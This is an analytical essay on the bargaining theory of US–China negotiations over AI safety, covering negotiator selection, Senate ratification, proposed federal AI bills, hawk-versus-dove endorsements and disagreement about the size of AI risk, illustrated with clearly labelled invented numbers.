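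This complicates the case for putting economic officials in charge of AI talks. Their appeal is largely that they can trade tariff cuts or chip licenses for cooperation on safety. But once a government can get a tariff cut in return for accepting a safety measure, it has a reason to send someone who appears not to want the measure.

### When an enthusiast does better

*Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) examines groups that decide by majority. An organizer assembles a coalition just large enough to pass a project, and the coalition's members share the benefits and tax everyone else. The organizer picks the delegates who like the project most, because they need the least persuading. An enthusiastic delegate is therefore more likely to be included in the coalition, but a reluctant one gets better terms if included.

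The voting rule determines which of these matters more. If almost everyone has to agree, few people are left to tax, and the coalition has to compensate most of those who dislike the project, so a government does better with a reluctant negotiator. If a small majority is enough, those left out lose more, so a government does better with an enthusiast. In the published version (2010), Harstad adds that weak protection for minorities also favors enthusiasts. He thinks the effect of voting rules may help explain why the Council of the European Union, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for blocking measures that the European Parliament would pass. Ministers in the Council also have national budgets to defend, which might explain it just as well.

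The model assumes that a majority can impose burdens on the minority. Hardly any forum on AI gives a majority that power. An agreement between Washington and Beijing needs the consent of both, the autonomous-weapons talks need everyone's consent, and the UN General Assembly generally can't bind the countries it outvotes. For now, the model predicts that governments will choose reluctant negotiators. A small council that could impose limits on other countries would change this, because a government outside it might do better with an official whom the founding members would welcome.

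When a negotiation covers several issues, negotiators can also differ in which one they care about most. In *Representation in Multi-Issue Delegated Bargaining*, Chakravorty (2018) models two sides that take turns making offers on two issues of different sizes, and finds that a principal does best with a representative whose preferences are closest to the *rival's*. This is because a representative who cares mainly about the smaller issue will settle for winning it and let the rival take most of the larger one.

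If A and B are both very patient and are dividing two goods, one of size 2 and one of size 6 (invented numbers), the best delegate for A may not share A's tastes. B values a unit of either good equally, while A values a unit of the smaller good at 1 and a unit of the larger at 0.5. A delegate who shares A's tastes wins all of the smaller good and 1 unit of the larger, for a total worth 2.5 to A. A delegate whose tastes are nearly the same as B's also wins all of the smaller good, but gets almost 2 units of the larger, for a total worth almost 3 to A. Similarly, an American delegate who cared only about incident alerts might concede too much on chips to get them, while one who cared about chips as much as the Chinese do would hold out for more. This is compatible with Schelling, since the delegate bargains hard over what the other side wants.

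### Delay

In the illustrative deal, failed talks are final, but real negotiators usually meet again. In *Delegated Bargaining*, Kosterina (2021) models a principal who doesn't know what an agreement would cost and a delegate who does. In each round, the principal decides whether to send the delegate or negotiate in person, and the other side makes an offer. The delegate benefits only from a deal they make themselves, much as a diplomat gets little credit for a deal the president closes.

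Sometimes the two sides agree at once. In other cases the opponent starts with an offer that the delegate will accept only if the cost is low. If the delegate refuses, the opponent raises its offers slowly, because the principal may take over and make the wait worthwhile. If the principal does take over, it settles immediately and on better terms than the delegate would have accepted, but without knowing the cost. The principal would do better to commit to using the delegate throughout, and any benefit from having a delegate comes in the opening rounds.

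Kosterina's example is the talks over Iran's nuclear program, which made little progress while the Iranian negotiators thought much as the Supreme Leader did. In 2013 Hassan Rouhani became president and put Javad Zarif, who was keener on a deal, in charge of the talks. The parties signed a deal in 2015. The sequence fits the model, but Iran was also under heavy economic sanctions, which would have made almost any negotiator more willing to settle.

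Trump likes to deal with foreign leaders directly, and has met Xi repeatedly in 2026. A Chinese official who gets a disappointing offer from Bessent could reasonably wait to raise the subject at the next summit. However, in Kosterina's model the opponent makes all the offers, which fits talks between a strong country and a weak one better than talks between the United States and China.

### Experiments with elected representatives

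In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues tested how people choose representatives and how people behave as representatives. They recruited 630 students at five German universities for a game modelled on climate talks. Each student started with €40, and each group had ten rounds to pay half of its total money into a "climate account". Members kept the rest if their group met this target, but had a 90 percent chance of losing it if the group fell short.

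In fifteen groups of six players and fifteen groups of 18, all players acted for themselves. Another fifteen groups of 18 were each divided into six "countries" of three, each with one representative who spent the money of all three members. Every group played three games. The computer picked the first representatives at random, and after each of the first two games, each country could re-elect its representative or choose someone else. In most groups, the candidates wrote short pledges before the vote.

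In the first game, 60 percent of the six-player groups reached the target, compared with 33 percent of the groups with representatives. The representatives also contributed less, relative to the target, than six people acting for themselves. Nobody had elected them yet, so the most likely reason is that acting for others who were watching made them more competitive.

The elections then favored selfish representatives, meaning those who gave less than a fair share or promised to. The representatives voters re-elected after the first game had given significantly less than those they voted out, though the difference after the second game was not significant. Re-elected selfish representatives stayed selfish in 34 of 42 cases. Other representatives increasingly made up for the selfish ones' shortfall, doing so in four of the fifteen groups in the first game and in ten by the third. Selfish representatives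 and the people they represented ended up better off than the others.

Selfish and fair players mostly voted for candidates like themselves, even though the result looks like strategic delegation. Players whose own pledges were selfish cast 71.3 percent of their votes for selfish candidates, and players with fair pledges cast 78.9 percent of theirs for fair ones. Under the theory, fair players should vote for selfish candidates, but only 14.6 percent of their votes went to one. Each voter's own pledge was also on the ballot, so some players may just have voted for themselves. The experiment is good evidence that hard representatives can win elections and do well, but much weaker evidence that people knowingly choose someone harder than they are.

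Pressure from home can have the same effect after the negotiator is chosen. In *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019) divided groups of twelve into four teams, each of which elected a delegate for the whole session. In one version, the delegate's two teammates sent messages suggesting how much to contribute. The delegates were free to ignore the messages and didn't have to win another election, but they contributed significantly less than people who acted for themselves. They mostly followed whichever teammate suggested the lower amount.

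Voters don't always want someone selfish. İriş and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which groups of nine players elected one person to set everybody's contribution. Most groups chose someone generous, probably because this person had no rival to bargain with. Hard bargaining doesn't always work against rivals. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), people played repeated games in which one player could try to get more than an equal share. That player succeeded only where giving in was the other player's best response. Elsewhere, cooperation broke down. A government thinking of sending a hard negotiator therefore needs a good idea of what the other side would do without a deal.

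### Whether governments chose their AI negotiators this way

An appointment alone doesn't show whether a government chose a negotiator because their preferences differed from its own. Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident. A finance minister who bargains hard over AI looks the same whether the president picked them for that or because they were already running the trade talks.

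The public information about Bessent doesn't fit the theory very well. A hard negotiator should want an AI agreement less than the president does, but Bessent had a long-standing interest in AI and proposed the incident channel when Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. The tactic also requires the president to leave the negotiating to his delegate, and Trump intervenes. He Lifeng is harder to judge, because his job explains his selection so well and little is known about his views on AI. An economic official might well care less about AI incidents than Xi does, but that would be true of most people who could have led the trade consultations.

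Both men's other duties are a further reason for doubt. In the 2008 voting paper, Harstad shows that choosing delegates for their bargaining position has greater drawbacks the more power they also hold at home. A Treasury secretary picked for indifference to AI risk would bring the same indifference to protecting American banks from AI-enabled attacks. Using a special envoy with no other job, as Washington partly did in Geneva in 2024, would reduce these drawbacks.

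A government can also end up with a hard negotiator by accident. If it distrusts people who have worked at safety-minded companies, as the removal of Collin Burns suggests, the officials who remain may care less about an agreement than the president does. The other side would face the same demands as if the government had planned it. A government might also choose a hard-liner to win domestic support for a deal rather than to get better terms. Showing that a government had followed Schelling's advice would require records of its reasons, or a pattern of passing over equally qualified people because they were too keen on a deal.

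## Mandates, ratification and reputation at home

A negotiator may have to refuse an offer they would personally accept because people at home would reject it. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the world trade talks of the late 1970s, recalled spending as much time negotiating with industry, labor and Congress as with foreign governments. Winning support at home for a deal on AI could be at least as hard, because the US government doesn't own the models it would be making promises about.

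### The two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) describes international negotiations as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each side's constituents decide whether to ratify it. They can only accept or reject the text, because any change reopens the talks. The constituents may be legislators, ministries, unions or generals. In 1930, for example, Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty.

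A side's *win-set*, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements its constituents would approve. The two sides can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap. Suppose A and B are negotiating how much access B's inspectors will get to A's data centers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A's constituents will accept anything up to 60, and B's insist on at least 40. If the negotiators settle halfway between the two limits, they agree on 50.

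| A's ratifiers accept up to (illustrative) | Possible deals | Halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| 45 | 40 to 45 | 42.5 |
| 35 | none | no deal |

A stricter legislature therefore helps A's negotiator until it makes the deal impossible. American negotiators used this leverage in the 1970s, when they told Panama that a new canal treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. The Senate approved the two treaties in 1978 by 68 votes to 32, one vote more than they needed. The Senate can also announce its limits in advance, as it did with the Byrd–Hagel resolution before the Kyoto climate talks.

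Warnings like this are easy to fake. A British diplomat whom Putnam quotes called them "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". The other side may respond by asking the negotiator to get domestic support for some flexibility before talks begin.

Sometimes a negotiator makes a promise in good faith and then can't get it approved. Putnam calls this *involuntary defection*, as opposed to breaking a promise out of self-interest. In the trade talks of the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to approve the change. The other side can find it hard to tell the two kinds of defection apart, especially since a government that has changed its mind may prefer to blame its legislature.

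Uncertainty about the ratifiers makes this worse. Suppose A's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 60, and neither negotiator knows it. If B asks for 50, A's ratifiers will refuse 60 percent of the time. B may still ask for it, because a 40 percent chance of getting 10 more than its minimum is worth 4 on average. Asking for 45 would succeed 60 percent of the time but be worth only 3 on average.

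Politics at home can also make an agreement easier to reach. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to try for faster growth and the United States promised to lift controls on its oil prices. Putnam found that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but couldn't get it adopted without that outside pressure. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant throughout while privately favoring the stimulus. American officials occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to put more pressure on Washington.

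Negotiations over AI might work similarly. Americans who oppose limits on AI developers often argue that China would use the delay to catch up. A Chinese commitment to comparable limits would weaken that argument and help the members of Congress who want limits anyway. But this depends on a group in Beijing also wanting limits for its own reasons, which is harder for outsiders to establish.

### Full authority or a later vote

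Letting the negotiator sign without a later vote avoids the risk of failed ratification. *Representing a democratic constituency in negotiations* (Cardona and Ponsati, 2015) compares this arrangement with one that requires ratification, for a group that must send one representative to bargain for it. It finds that most of the group prefers to give the representative full authority, provided that the group can choose the representative or set the majority needed for ratification. Most members prefer a later vote only when the group has little choice over these or when representatives are unreliable enough.

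An example with invented numbers shows one advantage of full authority. A's legislature has five members, who would accept at most 30, 45, 60, 70 and 80 on the scale above. If three of them must ratify, A's limit is 60 and the talks settle at 50. If the legislature instead gives full authority to the member whose limit is 45, the talks settle at 42.5, which every member prefers to 50. This works the same way as sending a hard negotiator. Requiring four votes for ratification would produce the same terms, but a legislature can't always change its voting rule for one agreement.

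The US Congress has very little of this flexibility, because the president picks the negotiator and the Constitution sets the majority needed to approve treaties. Cardona and Ponsati's result therefore suggests that legislators should want a vote on a major AI agreement, particularly if they don't trust the president. Presidents tend to want no such vote, and have several ways of avoiding the Senate.

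### The American routes

| Route | Who approves | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of senators present | 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and a majority in each house | It still needs votes in both houses |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | President | It can't go beyond the president's existing powers |
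| Political commitment | President or an official | It has no legal force |

Lawyers call the agreements in both middle rows "executive agreements". Trade deals have usually gone through both houses of Congress, and presidents have used their own authority for many narrower agreements. The best-known political commitment is probably the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty and Donald Trump abandoned in 2018. The understandings on AI that Washington and Beijing have announced so far also look like political commitments.

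A political commitment is quick and flexible, which suits a technology that changes every few months. But the other side will discount the commitment if it doubts that the next president will keep it. A treaty is somewhat safer, but presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved.

Choosing an easier route also gives up leverage. A president who can sign alone can't plausibly tell Xi Jinping that the Senate won't allow a concession. A president who intends to seek 67 Senate votes can make that argument, but may lose the vote.

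Congress would probably accept some kinds of AI deal much more readily than others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the first week of December 2026, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the diversion of the company's chips to China. Huang said he had been unaware of it. In that atmosphere, a deal that granted chip licenses in exchange for Chinese safety measures would be hard to defend, and Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are planning more hearings. Limits on AI itself look easier to defend. A poll by Transformer, the newsletter that published the article, found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

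### What a US negotiator can deliver

The US government can keep promises about its own conduct without much help, such as staffing an incident channel, sharing the testing methods of its evaluation center, CAISI, or keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons. Promises about what OpenAI or Anthropic will do are harder to keep, because those companies aren't parties to an agreement between governments. Even a treaty may need a further act of Congress before it binds anyone inside the country. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a president couldn't make Texas courts follow an international judgment when Congress had passed no law to implement it.

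Most of what the US government can currently offer on frontier models depends on the companies' consent. Both the June arrangement for testing models before release and the September accord with six companies are voluntary. The vice president presented the voluntary approach as a choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

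On 3 December, company leaders and the chairs of the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An American negotiator could point to those audits, if they happen, in talks with China. But a foreign government would have no legal complaint if a company dropped out, and one dropout might be enough to ruin an agreement. If each of the six companies independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping its word for a year (an invented figure), the chance that all six would do so is only about 53 percent.

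"Voluntary" may understate the government's influence over these companies. The government buys from them, controls their exports, and has already restricted who may use one of Anthropic's models. Hashim and colleagues think a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does. Informal pressure can get results, but it is hard to promise to another country because it depends on who is in office and whether they care.

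After the Bonn summit, Congress kept blocking an end to controls on oil prices, so Jimmy Carter eventually used administrative powers that the president already had. For AI, Congress would probably have to create the equivalent powers first.

### The three federal proposals

Members of Congress have made three serious proposals to do that, none of which is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on Hashim and colleagues' comparison.

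| Proposal | What the government could require | Direct limits on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Evaluation by independent organizations, without binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Federal approval before release, using independent organizations to check models | No |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Compliance with federal standards, and testing by government evaluators inside companies before internal or outside use | Yes |

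The proposals would let American negotiators make different promises to China. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could promise that outsiders would check advanced models, but not that every model would meet a common standard. Under the MONITOR Act, they could promise that no advanced model would go on sale without federal approval. Neither act would help as much with a model that a company used internally to build its successor, which an agreement on pacing would also need to cover.

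The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what such an agreement would need. Under it, CAISI could require developers to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, impose civil penalties and require companies to report incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Without such reports, a government can't reliably warn China about incidents at its companies.

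The act's worst weakness is its timetable. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in March 2027, that would be September 2028. A negotiator could therefore promise an emergency halt long before promising limits on the pace of AI development.

The sponsors also need votes. Only one of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act, has backers from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican. The original FRONTIER Act had more Republican support. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, and it would have set uniform national rules partly to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revision leaves stronger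 state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Any of these bills would also need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

Until one of these bills passes, an honest American offer on frontier models could include only the government's own conduct, the companies' voluntary commitments and a promise to ask Congress for more, so China may reasonably offer less in return.

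### Approval in China

China also has a formal ratification process. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, ratifies treaties and important agreements, while the State Council (the cabinet) approves many lesser ones. In practice the Communist Party's leaders decide first, so the legislature is very unlikely to reject an agreement publicly. For an agreement on frontier AI, those leaders would almost certainly be Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee.

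A Chinese negotiator still faces constraints at home. Putnam criticized an earlier model of Cold War talks for assuming that the Soviet leadership faced none. Ministries, the military and the security services can object before Xi decides, or carry out an agreement slowly afterwards. Each would have grounds to object to inspectors in Chinese data centers.

In the 2019 US-China trade talks, for example, Vice Premier Liu He, who held much the same role that He Lifeng has now, spent months negotiating a draft of nearly 150 pages. Reuters reported that Beijing sent it back in early May with extensive deletions, including the removal of commitments to change Chinese laws. American officials accused China of reneging. But Liu may have agreed to more than the leadership would accept, which would make the reversal an involuntary defection. There was no vote that could have shown the Americans which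 explanation was right.

This secrecy somewhat reduces the Chinese side's leverage. A Chinese negotiator who warns that the military will never accept inspectors may be telling the truth, but can't point to 34 senators who would block the treaty, as an American could. Once Xi has approved an agreement, however, Beijing has more power to impose it on Chinese developers than Washington has over American ones.

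### Why a hawk may sell a deal better

People at home usually know less about a deal than the person who negotiated it, so they have to judge it partly by who recommends it. Here, a *hawk* is someone known for distrusting the other side, and a *dove* is someone known for wanting agreements with it. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a hawk whose long record of anticommunism made it easier for him to visit Beijing in 1972 without looking naive.

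Cukierman and Tommasi (1998), in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?*, explained this with a model in which politicians know more than voters about whether a policy is needed, and voters are unsure of the politicians' leanings. Voters who see a dove propose peace can't tell whether conditions favor it or the dove just likes peace. A hawk's proposal is more convincing because a hawk would normally avoid proposing peace. The same reasoning applies to populist parties that introduce market reforms.

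Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all possible deals are good. A hawk endorses 80 percent of the good deals and 10 percent of the bad ones, while a dove endorses 95 percent of the good deals and 70 percent of the bad ones. The results for 100 deals are as follows.

| Endorsed by (illustrative) | Good deals | Bad deals | Chance that an endorsed deal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 40 | 5 | 89% |
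| Dove | 47.5 | 35 | 58% |

If senators want to be at least 60 percent sure before they vote for a deal, they will reject everything the dove recommends, including many good agreements.

The hawk's endorsement is valuable because the hawk rejects most bad deals. An endorsement from someone who talks tough but would back anything the president signed gives senators no new information, so their confidence that the deal is good stays at 50 percent. For this reason, a cabinet member's praise for a Trump agreement would probably persuade few skeptics. Support from a China hawk in the Senate who doesn't need to please the White House would be more useful.

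AI complicates the labels, because a person can distrust China, doubt the dangers of AI, or both. Dario Amodei's support for an agreement to slow down would surprise nobody, so it would be weak evidence that slowing down was necessary. It would be stronger evidence that the agreement was safe from Chinese cheating, because Amodei also wants to keep export controls on China. Support from David Sacks, who attacked Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, would be more persuasive evidence that limits were needed.

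Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested the idea in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, using survey experiments with Americans. Respondents judged the performance of a hypothetical president. The researchers randomly varied whether the president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove, and whether the president sought better relations with a rival or kept the existing policy. This let them measure what each kind of president gained or lost by being conciliatory, separately from people's general liking for hawks or doves.

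Hawks did better whether the conciliatory effort succeeded or failed. Respondents were more confident that conciliation was wise when a hawk pursued it, as Cukierman and Tommasi's model would predict. They were also more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate, which is a separate advantage. Random assignment makes this better evidence than Nixon's trip, which people remember partly because it worked. Still, respondents judged a short description of an imaginary president, without hearing months of attacks from rival politicians. The experiments also tested presidents rather than appointed negotiators.

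The main objection is that hawks make fewer offers. Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, modeled leaders who can make overtures to a distrusted rival but must answer to voters. Doves are keener to make overtures, but they can suffer more political damage if the rival exploits one.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the dove opens talks at every opportunity and the hawk at only half of them. Out of 100 opportunities, the hawk now brings back 20 good deals and 2.5 bad ones, while the dove still brings back 47.5 good deals and 35 bad ones. If ratifiers accept a 55 percent chance that a deal is good, the dove gets more than twice as many good deals ratified as the hawk, but also far more bad ones. If they require a 60 percent chance, they ratify none of the dove's deals. So a hawk is most useful when people at home are suspicious, and a dove may do better when they are open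 to a deal or when a bad deal would do little harm.

A government can also have the dove negotiate and the hawk then judge the text independently. Both will endorse 38 of the 50 good deals and 3.5 of the 50 bad ones, so an agreement they both endorse is good 92 percent of the time. This works only if the hawk sees the full terms and is free to say no.

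## Bargaining when nobody knows how much an agreement is worth

Nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI will become, which country will lead in it, or how much a country would lose by slowing down. Economists would call this *shared uncertainty*, because no party knows the facts. Better spying might uncover a rival's secrets, but it wouldn't settle these questions. Negotiators therefore have to value an agreement using their own beliefs, which can differ widely even between two well-informed people.

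### When the two sides disagree about the risk

In this example with invented numbers, two sides, A and B, would each lose 100 in an AI disaster. An agreement would halve the chance of a disaster, but each side would lose 10 from the restraint it requires. A thinks the chance is 30 percent without an agreement and 15 percent with one, so it expects the agreement to save it 15 and leave it 5 better off after the loss from restraint. B thinks the chance is only 15 percent without an agreement, so it expects to save 7.5 and end up 2.5 worse off.

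They can still make a deal if A pays B between 2.5 and 5. The Nash solution is a payment of 3.75, which leaves each side 1.25 better off by its own estimate. But the result changes if B's negotiator doesn't share the government's view of the risk.

| B's negotiator puts the risk at (illustrative) | Payment agreed | B's gain, by its government's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | −2.5 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0 |
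| 15% (same as the government) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | no deal | 0 |

A negotiator for B who puts the risk at 5 percent wants at least 7.5. A won't pay more than 5, so the two can't agree, even though B's government would have accepted 2.5. Choosing a negotiator can therefore mean choosing which estimate of the risk to bargain from. A negotiator who is mildly skeptical of the risk gets B better terms, just as a hard negotiator would, while one who is as worried as A agrees to a deal that B's government would reject.

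A belief, unlike a preference, can be mistaken. If the true risk is 30 percent, each side would gain 5 from the agreement without any payment, and both forgo that gain when the skeptic refuses. If the true risk is 5 percent, the refusal saves each side from spending 10 to avoid an expected loss of 2.5. A government therefore needs to consider which candidate is more likely to be right about AI, as well as which one will get the better price.

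### What the two governments have said

In an interview titled *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (Zhang, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, attributes a widely quoted estimate of a 20 percent risk of catastrophe to pioneers of the field, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He adds that industries such as aviation accept only risks far below 1 percent. In the illustrative case, the agreement breaks even at a 20 percent risk, so people whose estimates are slightly above and slightly below that figure would reach opposite conclusions. Neither government appears to have published a figure.

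On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published an essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, under the byline Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unintended goals, which could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November.

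Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). But the warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, attacks on power grids and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing Yuan blames export controls for reducing trust between the major powers and doesn't call for slowing AI down. Some readers think the essay reflects the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

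Other Chinese statements are mixed. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September, lists loss of control as a risk and, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe. But Thorbecke reports that Beijing has also dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and treated calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

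American officials have been vaguer about the size of the risk. On 20 November, Trump said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". This is better evidence of an understanding than the earlier press report of "minimum guardrails", but Trump did not say what the guardrails are. According to jacquesthibs, Bessent said the leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. An official could say all of this whether they believed the chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent or 40 percent.

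These remarks don't reliably show what either government privately believes. In the illustrative case, B's government gets 3.75 if A thinks B puts the risk at 15 percent, and 5 if A thinks B puts it at 10 percent. A would also pay less if A seemed less worried. Both therefore have a reason to understate their fears while bargaining. They may also have reasons to exaggerate them, such as getting a rival to slow down first or persuading their own officials to enforce new rules. What a government is willing to give up is probably better evidence of its beliefs.

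### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Uncertainty can also make a deal easier to reach. In *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), the political scientist Oran Young applied the "veil of uncertainty", an idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, to international bargaining. People who can't predict how a rule will affect them have a reason to choose one that would be tolerable wherever they end up. In *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), Young distinguishes this from the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls, who asks people to imagine that they don't know their own place in society. Negotiators behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are but not how the rule will affect them.

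Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement to slow AI is worth 12 to whichever country would have fallen behind and −2 to whichever would have led. While each country has an even chance of leading, the agreement has an expected value of 5 to each. Once it is clear which country would lead, that country will refuse to sign unless the other compensates it by at least 2.

This works only if the countries are unsure enough. A government that is 90 percent confident of leading values the same agreement at −0.6. If both are that confident, both refuse, and no payment from one to the other can fix this, because each expects the deal to leave it worse off. They can't both be right, but they may not find that out until much later.

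Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, found the same benefit from early talks in a model of three countries deciding whether to cut pollution together, and concluded that better scientific information could do harm. Finus and Pintassilgo describe the model in a later paper with the same main title. Each unit of cuts benefits all three countries, though by different amounts, and further cuts become steadily more expensive. Countries that join the agreement choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group, while any country that stays out chooses only for itself.

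In one version of the model, a unit of cuts is worth 1 to one country, 2 to another and 3 to the third, and making *y* units of cuts costs a country *y*²/2. Before they know which is which, each expects a unit to be worth 2. Each would then expect 18 from joining a full agreement, the same as from staying out while the other two cooperated, and 10 if there were no agreement. The model assumes that a country joins when it is indifferent, so all three join. The payoffs are very different once the countries know how much a unit is worth to each of them.

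| What a unit of cuts is worth (illustrative) | All three join | This country alone stays out | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 22.5 | 13.5 |

The first country leaves because it gets nothing from the full agreement and would get 10.5 outside it. The second would then get 9.5 from an agreement with the third, less than the 10 it would get with no agreement, so it leaves too. The three countries' total falls from 54 to 29.

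Payments can prevent this. The full agreement produces 54, and the three countries need 51 between them to stay in. Fujita, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, likewise finds that with side payments it makes little difference whether countries negotiate before or after they learn. The veil is therefore most useful where payments are hardest to arrange. Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measures how difficult an agreement is by the size of the payment it needs. In Kolstad's model, two countries with equal costs need no payment if they agree before they know their benefits. If they wait until they know, one of them will need compensation about 71 percent of the time.

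Finus and Pintassilgo also show that the harm comes from learning who gains. If countries are unsure only about how large the benefits are for everyone, more information makes them better off, because their estimates move together. So research into how dangerous AI is, such as the UN scientific panel's reports, should threaten an agreement much less than news about who is ahead. But the same test can reveal both, because a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its newest model also learns that it can build such a model.

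The historical evidence doesn't clearly favor the veil either. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of a century of public health agreements, which concluded that countries are unlikely to cooperate systematically when cooperation is costly and its benefits are uncertain. Risk aversion may also keep some countries out of an agreement. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, find that when risk-averse countries try to reduce a shared harm, uncertainty tends to make an agreement's members do more but leaves it with fewer members.

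### Whether to wait

One objection to early agreement is that waiting lets governments avoid restraint they don't need. In the earlier example, each side would lose 100 in a disaster. Suppose both sides think the risk is equally likely to be 45 percent or 5 percent. An agreement now is worth 2.5 to each. If research will show which figure is right in a year, they could wait and agree only if the risk is high. Agreement would then be worth 12.5 to each, and because there is an even chance of this, waiting is worth 6.25 on average.

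But a later agreement may achieve less, for example because more countries can build dangerous systems by then. If it would cut the risk by a third instead of a half, waiting is worth 2.5, the same as agreeing now. If it would cut the risk by less than a third, they should agree now.

The two sides could also agree now to slow down later if a test both accept finds a particular dangerous capability. Suppose both think a disaster is possible only if that capability appears, and that the chance of disaster would then be 50 percent. A thinks the capability has a 60 percent chance of appearing and B thinks 30 percent, so their overall risk estimates are still 30 and 15 percent. If the capability appears, restraint saves each side 25 and costs 10. The conditional agreement is therefore worth 9 to A and 4.5 to B, with no payment between them. Even the negotiator who put the overall risk at 5 percent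 would sign, expecting to gain 1.5.

Kolstad leaves such agreements out of the model as politically unlikely. They look more promising for AI, because governments and companies already test for particular capabilities. But the test has to be reliable and come early enough for restraint to work. Negotiators who disagree about the risk could then work on the test, where technical experts can help, instead of trying to change each other's minds about the future.

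### When both sides expect to do better later

Overconfidence is a common explanation for why talks drag on. Yildiz gives a simple example in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003). Two people are dividing a dollar that will shrink if they wait, say to 60 cents tomorrow and nothing afterwards. Each is certain that they will make tomorrow's offer, which the other would have to accept. Each therefore wants at least 60 cents today, and they can't both have it.

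Yildiz's main result, which is more surprising, is that two people agree at once if both will stay optimistic for long enough and both know this. Suppose the dollar shrinks to 60 cents on the second day, 36 on the third and 21.6 on the fourth and last, and each person is always sure of making every future offer. They know they would disagree on the third day, since both would wait for the fourth, expecting to get the whole 21.6 cents. On the second day, either would therefore accept 21.6 cents, leaving 38.4 for whoever makes the offer. Neither can hope to get more than that by waiting, so on the first day they can easily divide the dollar in a way that satisfies both.

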